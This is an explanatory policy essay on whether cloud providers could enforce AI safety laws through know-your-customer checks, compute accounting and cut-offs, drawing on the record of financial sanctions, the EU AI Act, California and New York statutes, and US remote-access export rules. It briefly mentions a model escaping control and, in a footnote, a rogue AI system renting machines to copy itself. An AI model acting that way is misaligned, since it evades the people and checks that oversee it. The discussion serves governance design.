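# Cloud Providers as Enforcers of AI Safety Rules, Judged by the Record of Financial Sanctions

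## How states use hubs, and what a cloud provider is

Governments enforce many of their rules through private firms. Banks, for example, must identify their customers, report suspicious transfers and turn away anyone on a sanctions list, or risk heavy penalties. This makes them regulatory intermediaries, meaning private companies that the law requires to check or restrain their customers. Especially since 2001, the United States and its allies have used banks and payment networks to monitor terrorist groups, companies and whole states, and sometimes to shut them out of the financial system.

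Some researchers want to apply the same method to artificial intelligence. Developers need vast amounts of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, and many rent it from cloud companies. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, suggested that governments could have these companies monitor large-scale use and carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks, as banks do, to find out who a customer is, who controls it and why it wants the service. A cloud company could then, in principle, report a developer that breaks safety rules or cut it off. How well this would work depends a good deal on how closely renting compute resembles banking.

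### How a payment crosses a border

Suppose a textile firm in Istanbul owes a supplier in Hanoi one million dollars. The firm's bank has no branch in the United States, but it keeps a dollar account with a large New York bank, its correspondent bank, which makes payments from the account on instruction. The supplier's bank in Hanoi has its own New York correspondent. The Istanbul bank charges the firm and instructs its correspondent to pay. The correspondent deducts a million dollars from the Istanbul bank's account and pays the Hanoi bank's correspondent, which adds the same amount to the Hanoi bank's account. The Hanoi bank then credits the supplier. Bankers call the step between the two New York banks clearing, and they do it through CHIPS, a private clearing house, or Fedwire, the US central bank's transfer system.

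SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, carries the payment instructions. It holds no customers' accounts and moves no money. It is a cooperative owned by banks, based near Brussels and subject to Belgian and EU law. The New York banks are subject to US law even when, as here, neither buyer nor seller has any connection with the United States. A hub is a firm or system that is hard to avoid because so many others in a network depend on it. One ordinary payment runs through two kinds of hub in two jurisdictions.

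### Why networks grow hubs

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Farrell and Newman give the best-known account of what states can do with such positions. They argue against a liberal school of thought, associated with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, which held that globalisation creates many centres and mutual dependence, so lopsided relationships should even out over time.

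Farrell and Newman start from network theory. A network consists of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. In the standard model of a growing network, the chance that a newcomer attaches to a node is proportional to the number of ties that node already has. A node with a hundred ties therefore attracts newcomers ten times as often as a node with ten, and the gap between them grows. Commercial motives also favor large nodes, because a messaging service is worth more to each bank the more banks already use it, and large operators have lower costs. Once a few hubs dominate, a user who leaves alone loses connections and gains little, so a challenger has to persuade many users to move together.

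SWIFT's history fits the model, although banks founded it to avoid depending on a much smaller hub. In the early 1970s banks sent payment instructions by telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, built a proprietary replacement. Its competitors in Europe and America worried about depending on that system, so they founded SWIFT in 1973. SWIFT sent its first message in 1977, when some 500 firms in 22 countries used it. In 1997 the European Commission, applying competition law, found that SWIFT held a monopolistic position and made it admit more institutions, which increased the number that depended on it. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

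No government planned this, but governments can use the result in two ways. First, a state can learn what others do by drawing information from the hubs they use. Farrell and Newman named this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a single guard could observe every inmate. Second, a state can shut a target out of a network by commanding the network's hubs, which is called the chokepoint effect. Both differ from older forms of economic pressure, in which a state closes its own market or withholds its own goods. A state that commands a hub can monitor or block a payment from Istanbul to Hanoi even if it has no other connection to that payment.

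To do this, a state needs legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub, and if the hubs lie in several countries, those countries have to act together. It also needs domestic institutions that can use that jurisdiction: a statute, an agency with staff and powers, and political norms that permit the use. In the US, the agency is the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers sanctions. The EU had SWIFT on its territory but no equivalent office, and according to Farrell and Newman it could exercise control only when its member states, pressed by Washington, agreed unanimously on sanctions. Neither effect is available in a market without a hub, such as oil, which has many sellers and buyers.

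### Why SWIFT and the internet came out differently

Farrell and Newman tested the argument on two cases. In finance, the United States and Europe together met both conditions and obtained both effects. The Treasury used SWIFT's records after the September 2001 attacks, at first in secret. In 2012, joint American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

The internet also developed hubs, although its designers meant it to have no centre. About 300 undersea cables carried 97 percent of the traffic between continents, and a handful of American companies held a huge share of the world's data. The United States used this position to collect vast amounts of information, for instance through the PRISM programme, which compelled technology companies to hand over records on foreigners. But it largely refrained from cutting other countries off.

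The two authors give two reasons. Since the 1990s Washington had left online business mostly to regulate itself, and it had no institution that could require technology companies to police or expel others, as it could require correspondent banks to do. Successive administrations also believed that an open internet served American commerce and the spread of democracy, so they had little interest in a chokepoint. A single case cannot show which reason was more important. The difference matters in practice because a government that lacks the institutions has to build them, which takes longer than changing its mind.

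Farrell and Newman presented the two cases as a test of plausibility, and two cases cannot establish a general law. They do name cloud providers among the internet's emerging central hubs. By their account, the cloud in 2019 resembled the internet case, in which the United States had ample jurisdiction but few means of exclusion. American officials and legislators have since turned to remote access, which means using a data centre's chips over a network without possessing them, but they have done so with export control in mind.

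### How developers rent compute

A data centre is a building full of computers, with the power supply and cooling they need. The most important machines for AI are accelerators, chips designed to do many calculations in parallel, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. Engineers mount several accelerators in a server and join many servers into a cluster with very fast links, so that thousands of chips can work on one job. The links matter nearly as much as the chips, because chips constantly exchange intermediate results during a training run. Heim and colleagues estimated in 2024 that advanced systems require tens of thousands of top-end chips.

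A customer reaches these machines through an account, which records its name, means of payment, login credentials and the machines it may use. A small customer can open an account online and rent a single accelerator by the hour. A leading AI developer negotiates a contract that may run for years and cover entire buildings of machines. The provider can suspend either account. A cloud company is more like the correspondent bank in New York than like SWIFT in this respect, because it both holds the account and performs the service.

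Hyperscalers are the few largest cloud providers, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Neoclouds are newer, smaller companies that mainly rent out accelerators. Both are compute providers, a term for any firm that makes large-scale computing available to AI developers, including its own AI division. Google, for example, trains its Gemini models on its own machines.

Customers buy two kinds of service from these firms. A customer can rent hardware and run its own software on it. It may train a model, run one or simulate the weather, and the provider usually does not see which, though it does see the number and type of chips, the hours of use and the volume of internet traffic. A customer can also send requests over the internet to a finished model, which runs on servers that its developer or a cloud company controls. The customer then never holds the model's weights,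 the numbers that encode what the model has learned, and the operator of the service can filter or refuse each request.

Hyperscalers often rent out hardware and also sell access to other companies' finished models, so a developer may be both a hyperscaler's tenant and its supplier. Rules about how powerful models are built mostly affect hardware rental, while rules about how the public uses them affect the sale of model access.

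Only some of the forces that made SWIFT a hub apply to cloud computing. Banks join SWIFT because other banks use it, but an AI developer gains little from other developers renting from the same provider. Developers go to large providers for their scale, since few companies can buy chips by the hundred thousand and find the electricity to run them. Heim and colleagues describe the supply of compute as significantly concentrated, though less so than the design and manufacture of chips. This concentration may be easier to escape than SWIFT's, because a developer with enough money can leave without waiting for others.

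### The safety laws of late 2026

A safety obligation is a legal duty meant to prevent serious harm from an AI system. The main ones are in the EU's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Each law relies on a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a duty applies, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a chip). The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains the European thresholds. The American ones are in the statutory text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

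| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Above 10²³ FLOP as a guide to what counts as a general-purpose model; above 10²⁵ for presumed "systemic risk" | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Whom it binds | The company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name | Developers of models above the threshold, with heavier duties if group revenue exceeds $500 million a year | As in California |
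| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay (systemic-risk models) | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Status | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |

Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that speed, 10²³ FLOP takes about 100 chips for a month, 10²⁵ takes 10,000 and 10²⁶ takes 100,000. Newer chips are several times faster, so the number needed is falling. A university or a start-up could rent enough chips to cross the lowest European threshold, but only a very large customer could cross the American one.

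The AI Act calls the developer of a model its "provider", a term easily confused with the compute provider that rents out the chips. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some relief for open-source models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most capable and so poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may contest the presumption. Unless the challenge succeeds, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure both the model and its physical infrastructure. If the developer rents its machines, much of that infrastructure belongs to someone else. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities warrant it.

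California and New York require less testing and more disclosure. In both states a large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, follow that framework, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or causes over a billion dollars of damage, through help with weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised criminal conduct by the model, or its escape from control. Both states count the compute used for later fine-tuning towards the 10²⁶ threshold, and that total may be spread over many jobs and several cloud providers.

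New York amended its law before it took effect. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal in November and that a similar law in Illinois starts in 2027. The New York office that will run the scheme is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks.

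### Safety and export control

Unlike these laws, export controls are meant to deny technology to a rival state. They depend on who the user is and where, whereas safety obligations depend on what a model could do, whoever owns it. A Chinese developer that tests its models carefully may satisfy the AI Act while US law still forbids anyone to sell it the best chips, and a reckless American developer may break no export rule.

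In practice, safety rules and export controls can overlap. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The department cited a method of getting round the models' safeguards, which is a safety concern, but it acted through an export-control directive. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone until the government relented. Global access returned on 1 July.

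The government probably used export control partly because it had no other tool available. Perez finds that Congress has created no power to halt an AI system and that the state laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure. New York comes closest to setting a condition for operating. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, but it can meet that condition by filing the form and paying its share of the office's costs. The fines are small for companies of this size. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, or 0.2 and 0.6 percent of the revenue at which a developer counts as large.

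States also have trouble knowing which developers their laws cover. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as an arrangement that trusts companies to manage and disclose their risks while public bodies check the claims. But the developer knows how much compute went into a model and the state doesn't, so a developer that says nothing looks much like one below the threshold. California's legislature recognized this problem and required the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year from January 2027, taking into account whether parties other than the developer can verify them.

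The cloud provider is an obvious candidate for that other party. It has its own record of the chips used and for how long, and it can switch the machines off. Farrell and Newman wrote about states that coerce other states, whereas many of the developers here are American companies that an attorney general can already sue. For these companies, a duty on the cloud provider would add an independent record and a faster way to halt their work. For a foreign developer using American-owned machines, it might also extend the reach of American authorities. Perez proposes emergency authority to order a halt at the infrastructure layer, which would include cloud companies. Could a duty on cloud providers make the safety obligations enforceable?

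## What the law asks of cloud providers

Until recently, American export rules left cloud companies largely free to rent chips to customers who could not lawfully buy them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that its rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS treated shipping hardware abroad or letting a foreign user download code as an export, but not letting that user run software on an American server. A Chinese company that could not buy an Nvidia accelerator could therefore rent time on one in Singapore.

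Since 2024, officials and legislators have tried several times to impose duties on cloud companies. Nearly all the attempts concerned foreign users. The main exception was a California bill, which the governor vetoed.

### The customer-identification proposal of 2024

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that borrowed heavily from banking. It rested on two executive orders. Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984 in January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who rent American servers, and Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023 on the safe development of AI. In *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch, 2024), Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, analyzes the proposal.

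Under the proposal, an American cloud provider would have had to verify its customers' identities, keep records and make its foreign resellers do the same. If it learned that a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks, it would have had fifteen days to tell the department who the customer was, how much compute the run would use, when it would start and end, and how the customer protected the model's weights. In Farrell and Newman's terms, this was a panopticon. The reporting rule covered only foreign customers, so an American developer could have trained a model of any size without being reported.

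The proposal would also have let the department order "special measures", a term also used in American money-laundering law, against a foreign customer with a pattern of malicious cyber activity or a country with many such customers. Providers would have had up to 180 days to restrict that customer or the whole country, and each restriction would have lapsed after 365 days unless the department extended it. A developer with 100,000 H100s needs about a month to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so it could have completed several training runs of that size before a restriction took effect.

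Fist approved of the general approach but doubted that providers could apply it. The proposal defined the models mainly by their potential capabilities, which a provider cannot measure before a model exists, and by a size of "at least tens of billions of parameters". He wanted the department to adopt the compute thresholds in Biden's order. He also pointed out that a French AI lab might not want an American cloud company, often a direct competitor, to record how it trains its models. A customer rich enough to train a leading model could also afford shell companies and false papers.

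Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The revocation removed the basis for the training reports. Trump left his own 2021 order in place, so the department kept its authority to require customer identification, but it does not appear to have finished the rule.

### California's duties for computing clusters

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. Most of the bill concerned developers, but one section covered anyone who operated a computing cluster. The bill defined a cluster as machines joined by fast links with a peak capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, which requires between 50,000 and 100,000 H100s, depending on the number format.

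The duties began when a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, meaning one that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million. The operator then had to establish the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and judge whether the customer intended to train such a model. It had to log the IP addresses the customer connected from, keep records for seven years and give them to the attorney general on demand. It also had to be able to promptly shut down any machines the customer was using to train or run models.

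These were safety obligations, and they applied equally to customers from Sacramento and Shanghai. The attorney general could have used the operator's records to find a developer that had not disclosed a very large training run. California's present law leaves this gap. But the operator did not have to find out whether its customer had tested the model or written a safety plan, and the bill did not specify when the operator had to use the shutdown.

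Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected to its scope, saying that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whatever their use, and might give the public a false sense of security. He did not object specifically to the cluster duties. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept disclosure duties for developers but left out the section on clusters.

### Rules that follow the chip

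Federal officials meanwhile went back to regulating hardware. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with terms that varied by country, and controlled the weights of the most capable closed models. A large cloud company could have obtained a standing authorization to build data centres in most countries if it met security and reporting standards and kept most of its AI computing power in the United States and closely allied countries. The authorization would have enlisted the hyperscalers by offering them a privilege smaller competitors would have struggled to get. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it never did.

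A narrower rule followed in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200. BIS had presumed that it would refuse such sales, and it now agreed to consider them case by case if the exporter met a list of conditions. Several of these concern renting:

- The exporter must give BIS a description of the Chinese buyer's know-your-customer procedures.
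- It must list the remote users the buyer expects in eight countries, among them China, Russia and Iran, or with parent companies there.
- If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that it will keep military and weapons-related users off them. The buyer also may not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to users the licence does not disclose, unless BIS authorizes it.

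A company in China therefore checks the customers, but the American exporter answers to Washington and has to vouch for those checks. BIS has committed to confirming the certifications routinely, by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but that will be hard to do inside a Chinese data centre.

Both rules work through chips because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the department power over the export, re-export and foreign transfer of goods and technology. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would add remote access to that list, so that the department could license chip rentals as it does chip sales. The House of Representatives passed a version in September 2024, which the Senate did not take up, and passed it again in January 2026. The bill had probably not become law by mid-November, when the department was still regulating rental indirectly, through the chips.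 *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) mentioned a bill then pending in the Senate, which may be this one.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The strictest rule so far, which is 132 pages long, took effect on 19 November 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Department issued it without the usual prior notice and comment. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

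The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The Treasury also runs American financial sanctions, but the announcement does not explain why BIS didn't write the rule itself.

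The central provision is a new section of the export regulations, 15 C.F.R. § 744.24. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips abroad now needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a significant volume of compute to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country in "Country Group D:5", a list of more than twenty states under American arms embargoes that includes China, Iran and North Korea. BIS reviews applications case by case. Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains the details.

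**Knowledge.** In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. Officials may infer it from a deliberate failure to look, so a provider cannot protect itself by asking no questions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also requires data centres and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including indirect ownership. But a provider that checks properly and is still deceived may lack the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement. American sanctions law is stricter, because the Treasury can fine a bank for a forbidden payment even if the bank did not know it was forbidden.

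**Headquarters.** A company's nationality depends on where it is run from, not where its staff work. The Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company counts as Chinese, but the Shanghai office of a German company does not. A firm with its headquarters in Singapore and mostly Chinese shareholders is harder to classify, because the due-diligence duty covers its ownership but the licence requirement depends on its headquarters and ultimate parent.

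**Volume.** Compute counts as significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed. Data centres are counted together if a network lets them share resources and balance work as one system, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing a customer's chips among buildings connected in this way. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve these customers from the rest, and identifies the threshold and the method of adding up compute as matters for public comment.

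**Change of use.** Suppose a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips for a Japanese client. The client leaves, and the owner offers the chips to a company whose parent is in Beijing. The owner now needs a licence if the volume is above the threshold, even though no chip moves and even if the owner had no part in the original export. The same applies to American chips inside a foreign-made server, because the rule suspends the usual allowance for small amounts of American content.

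**Existing customers.** A data centre that was already supplying such companies when the rule came out has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Losing access to the next generation of chips could ruin a firm that rents them out, and the threat works even on companies over which American courts may have little power. Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier deployments are contestable. Morales reports that Nvidia has warned customers they could be sued for serving Chinese clients.

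**Recommendation systems.** The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or posts on a social network, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. A provider that relies on this exemption has to find out what the customer does with the chips.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), whoever the final customer is, because BIS sees a high risk that they will end up elsewhere. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if they file regular reports, which Stan describes as monthly. A US hyperscaler can therefore keep equipping its data centres in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence, and the reports give Washington a running record of where the chips go.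 BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing in the export-control system.

The rule applies abroad because the United States claims authority over advanced chips made anywhere with American technology, much as it has authority over dollar payments that clear in New York. But when Nvidia sells chips to a data centre in Virginia, it exports nothing, and BIS's summary describes the targets as overseas data centres. Renting the Virginia chips to a Chinese company therefore seems to remain outside the new licence requirement. The Remote Access Security Act could close that gap.

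### The threshold in chips

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it is processing. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, so the TPP is the same. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives about 760 H100s.

Nvidia's newer B200 performs 4,500 to 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, depending on its configuration. Its TPP is therefore 36,000 to 40,000, so 300 to 330 chips reach the threshold. That number will keep falling as chips improve, unless BIS raises the threshold.

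This is a low limit. The Diffusion Rule had an exception for small orders that, according to Faegre Drinker (2025), another law firm, allowed each buyer 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. The clusters SB 1047 covered were at least 65 times as large as the new threshold. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 760 H100s perform about 8 × 10²³ FLOP a month. They would pass the EU's lowest threshold, 10²³, in four days and reach 10²⁵, at which the EU presumes systemic risk, in a little over a year. They would need more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ in the California and New York laws. A customer at the limit could run existing models for many users, but it could not train a leading model from scratch in a useful amount of time.

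The two kinds of threshold also measure different things. TPP measures speed, so a provider can check a customer against the limit by counting the chips it has assigned to that customer. The safety laws set their thresholds in total operations, so someone has to add up jobs over months and know which ones belonged to the same model.

### Whether a host answers for its customer

BIS justifies the November rule partly by citing dangers that safety laws also address, including help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. But the rule does not require providers to ask any customer for a safety plan or test results.

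No law in force in the United States or the EU appears to make a cloud provider responsible for a customer's safety obligations. The California and New York statutes bind only developers. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that uses rented machines can meet its duty to secure them only by writing security terms into its contract with the provider. The Act requires suppliers of tools and services for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to agree in writing to help the system's maker comply, but it does not require them to check whether the maker does.

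The EU's Digital Services Act comes somewhat closer. Companies that store information for others, including cloud companies, can become liable if they know the information is illegal and do not remove it. The definition of illegal content is broad, and a regulator might try to apply it to a model offered to the public in breach of the AI Act. The definition would be a poor fit for a training run because the finished model does not yet exist.

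China has a rule that is closer in form, although it has nothing to do with testing AI models. A company that hosts websites on the mainland may connect a site only if the owner has registered it with the authorities, so the host has to check that its customer has met a legal duty before providing the service. A cloud provider could check New York's disclosure statement in the same way, because a large developer either has a current one on file or does not, but the RAISE Act leaves that check to the state.

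## The case for making cloud providers enforcers

The idea that cloud companies should check customers before renting them thousands of chips predates the safety laws it might now help to enforce. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for know-your-customer (KYC) checks in AI in May 2023. That July, Microsoft (2023) pledged to support them, along with a licensing regime for highly capable models. In October, Egan and Heim (2023) set out a design for the US government in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The two then joined six other researchers on a longer and more technical proposal, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which examined what else a provider could do for a regulator.

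Egan and Heim started from a gap in export controls that let Chinese companies rent restricted chips. No agency had a formal way to see how much those companies used. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, which they expected to cost American cloud companies business and push China towards its own suppliers. They wanted providers to identify large customers first. A provider would need a licence only to supply very large amounts of compute to companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of restricted foreign firms. The same checks could also be used for safety. If the government turned leading American developers' voluntary promises into law, a provider could confirm that a customer had kept them before giving it access.

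Heim and colleagues focused on safety rules and included American developers. They argued that governments were writing rules for these companies but had to rely largely on the companies' own reports, and that the companies had growing reasons to obscure the facts. Neither the EU's AI Act nor Biden's 2023 order provided a practical way to make spot checks or gather evidence. Under their proposal, cloud providers would give governments a second source of information, and developers would keep their own legal duties.

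### Four roles

Heim and colleagues give the provider four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

As a securer, the provider protects the developer's model weights, training data and methods from theft. It guards the data centre, updates firmware, runs firewalls and keeps customers' work separate. Large providers already do this well enough to stop opportunistic thieves, but probably not hackers backed by a state. Heim and colleagues therefore propose that the law require stronger security, as it does for companies that hold medical or defence data. This would help a European developer that has to secure infrastructure it only rents, though the developer would still be responsible for its own software and staff.

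As a record keeper, a cloud provider stores information on who rented which machines and for how long. Providers already have most of this information for billing. The role is passive, since the provider hands over the records only when the law requires it. Governments could use anonymous totals to follow the growth of AI development. After an accident, investigators could use the detailed records to find out who trained the model that caused it.

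A verifier compares what the customer has declared with data from the machines. It can check who the customer is, probably tell large-scale training from other work, and estimate how many operations the customer has used, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. It cannot currently tell whether the customer ran a particular safety test, because that would mean reading the customer's code and data. Some chips can certify facts about a job without exposing its contents, but in 2024 this technique, called confidential computing, was largely untried for this purpose. Heim and colleagues compare verification to a selective tax audit. If a powerful model appears that nobody has reported training, the regulator can ask providers to go back through their records.

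A cloud provider can enforce rules by refusing a customer, limiting its access to chips, stopping a single job or closing the account. Heim and colleagues rate closing an account as highly feasible, since providers already do it. Blocking one dangerous model among several that a customer runs would again require inspecting the customer's code. Heim and colleagues also separate enforcement from verification. The police may want a suspension because of intelligence the provider never had, and a breach the provider finds may lead to a fine from the regulator instead of a loss of service.

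Security serves the customer. The other three roles make the provider, to some degree, its customer's supervisor.

### One customer, from contract to cut-off

Suppose a start-up in Texas wants to rent 50,000 H100s for two months, and a future law requires developers to notify the government before they train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The law also forbids providers from serving developers that have not done so. No such law exists, but the steps below follow the two proposals.

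An order of this size goes through a sales team, so the provider can finish its checks before the work begins. Under Egan and Heim's list, the provider collects proof of incorporation, a tax number and the names of directors and senior managers. It also collects the birth date, nationality and home address of everyone who owns at least a quarter of the company or has substantial control over it. It checks these details against official registries, and asks what the compute is for and whether the start-up will sublet any of it.

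The provider would have to alert the government about some answers, such as a name on a sanctions list, strong links to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, or an order for far more computing power than today's best models need. Egan and Heim add in a footnote that the checks might also stop a rogue AI system from renting machines to copy itself, because it would have to pass as a legal entity.

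Once the work starts, the provider counts:

total operations = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × seconds in use

The start-up's 50,000 H100s, running at 40 percent of their peak speed, perform about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, or 1.7 × 10²⁴ a day. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. The start-up would receive these on days 30 and 47 and cross the threshold of 10²⁶ operations on day 59. The warnings matter most for a customer that adds machines gradually and never negotiates a large contract. If such a customer reaches the threshold without completing the checks, the provider ends its access.

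The count gives only an upper limit on the size of any one model, because developers also use compute on experiments and abandoned attempts. Egan and Heim put the total at two to four times what the final training run uses. So the provider has to ask the start-up what it trained. The start-up might reply that it trained several smaller models, all below the threshold. The provider would then look for evidence against this, such as a steady run of many weeks across all 50,000 chips.

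If the start-up did train one large model, the provider asks for proof that it notified the government. The provider could also ask about the duties in the state laws. Checking that a safety framework is online would be as easy as checking New York's disclosure statement. But the provider could not tell whether the start-up follows its framework, and would rarely know of incidents the start-up failed to report.

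Suppose the start-up has no proof. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report a customer only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, although a regulator might want notice of every very large run. The provider then withholds further compute until the start-up files its notice. The start-up could appeal, or correct the mistake and resume.

American law does not yet support this last step. The emergency powers behind the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal cover only foreign persons. The Defense Production Act, which Biden used to make American developers report, lets the government collect information from companies but does not provide for continuing supervision. Heim and colleagues conclude that the government would probably need new legislation, with formal rules on when a developer loses access and who decides.

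### What the proposals take from airlines and banks

Heim and colleagues compare cloud providers to airlines, which already keep security plans and passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding when the rules require it. Airline staff mostly check names and documents against rules and don't have to judge how dangerous a passenger is. A cloud provider that only checked for a filed notice would be doing much the same work, but one that had to assess a developer's safety practices would need a different kind of expertise.

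The main model is banking. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, American banks must find out who really owns a customer, look harder at risky customers, monitor accounts and report to FinCEN, a Treasury bureau. Egan and Heim adapted most of these requirements and drew warnings from how they worked in practice. Between 1972 and 1985 regulators did not enforce the reporting rules, and few banks complied. In 1985 a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people split their money into smaller amounts, a practice called structuring.

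Egan and Heim therefore want substantial fines, rewards for employees who report violations, and a new unit in the Commerce Department to run the scheme. Compliance with financial-crime rules cost American institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022, but Egan and Heim expect their scheme to be a light burden because it would cover a small number of customers at a few large providers.

A developer could copy structuring by dividing its training among several cloud companies. Heim and colleagues think this would be hard because each new generation of leading models needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold sits just above today's models, a developer training the next generation would need more than ten large providers to stay below it at each one. The argument is weaker for a developer that needs only two or three times the threshold. Heim and colleagues would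 have providers watch the rate of use as well as the total, since a customer that trains a model in stages at different companies may never reach the limit at any of them.

Providers could catch more of this by comparing customers, but competitors that share such information may break antitrust law. Egan and Heim suggest new guidance or legislation, and a technique called private set intersection, which lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. Shell companies are another weakness. Egan and Heim hoped that a rule due in January 2024, requiring companies to report their real owners to FinCEN, would expose some of them, but the Treasury exempted American companies from the rule in March 2025.

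### Later versions

Most of the American proposals from 2026 extend the record keeping. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers total each customer's FLOP from billing and usage records and report the totals twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security or to accredited auditors. The purpose is export control, but a safety regulator could use the same totals to look for developers that have not reported to it.

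Egan and Heim left out inference, the running of finished models. *Beyond Training* (2026) extends identity checks and record keeping to it, because the companies that rent out training clusters also handle requests to finished models. The paper also cites the objection that anyone can download open-weight models and run them in so many places that a few cloud providers no longer control access. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) is more doubtful about monitoring inference, because monitoring customers at the necessary scale may be neither legal nor commercially viable, and a dangerous use may not need enough compute to stand out.

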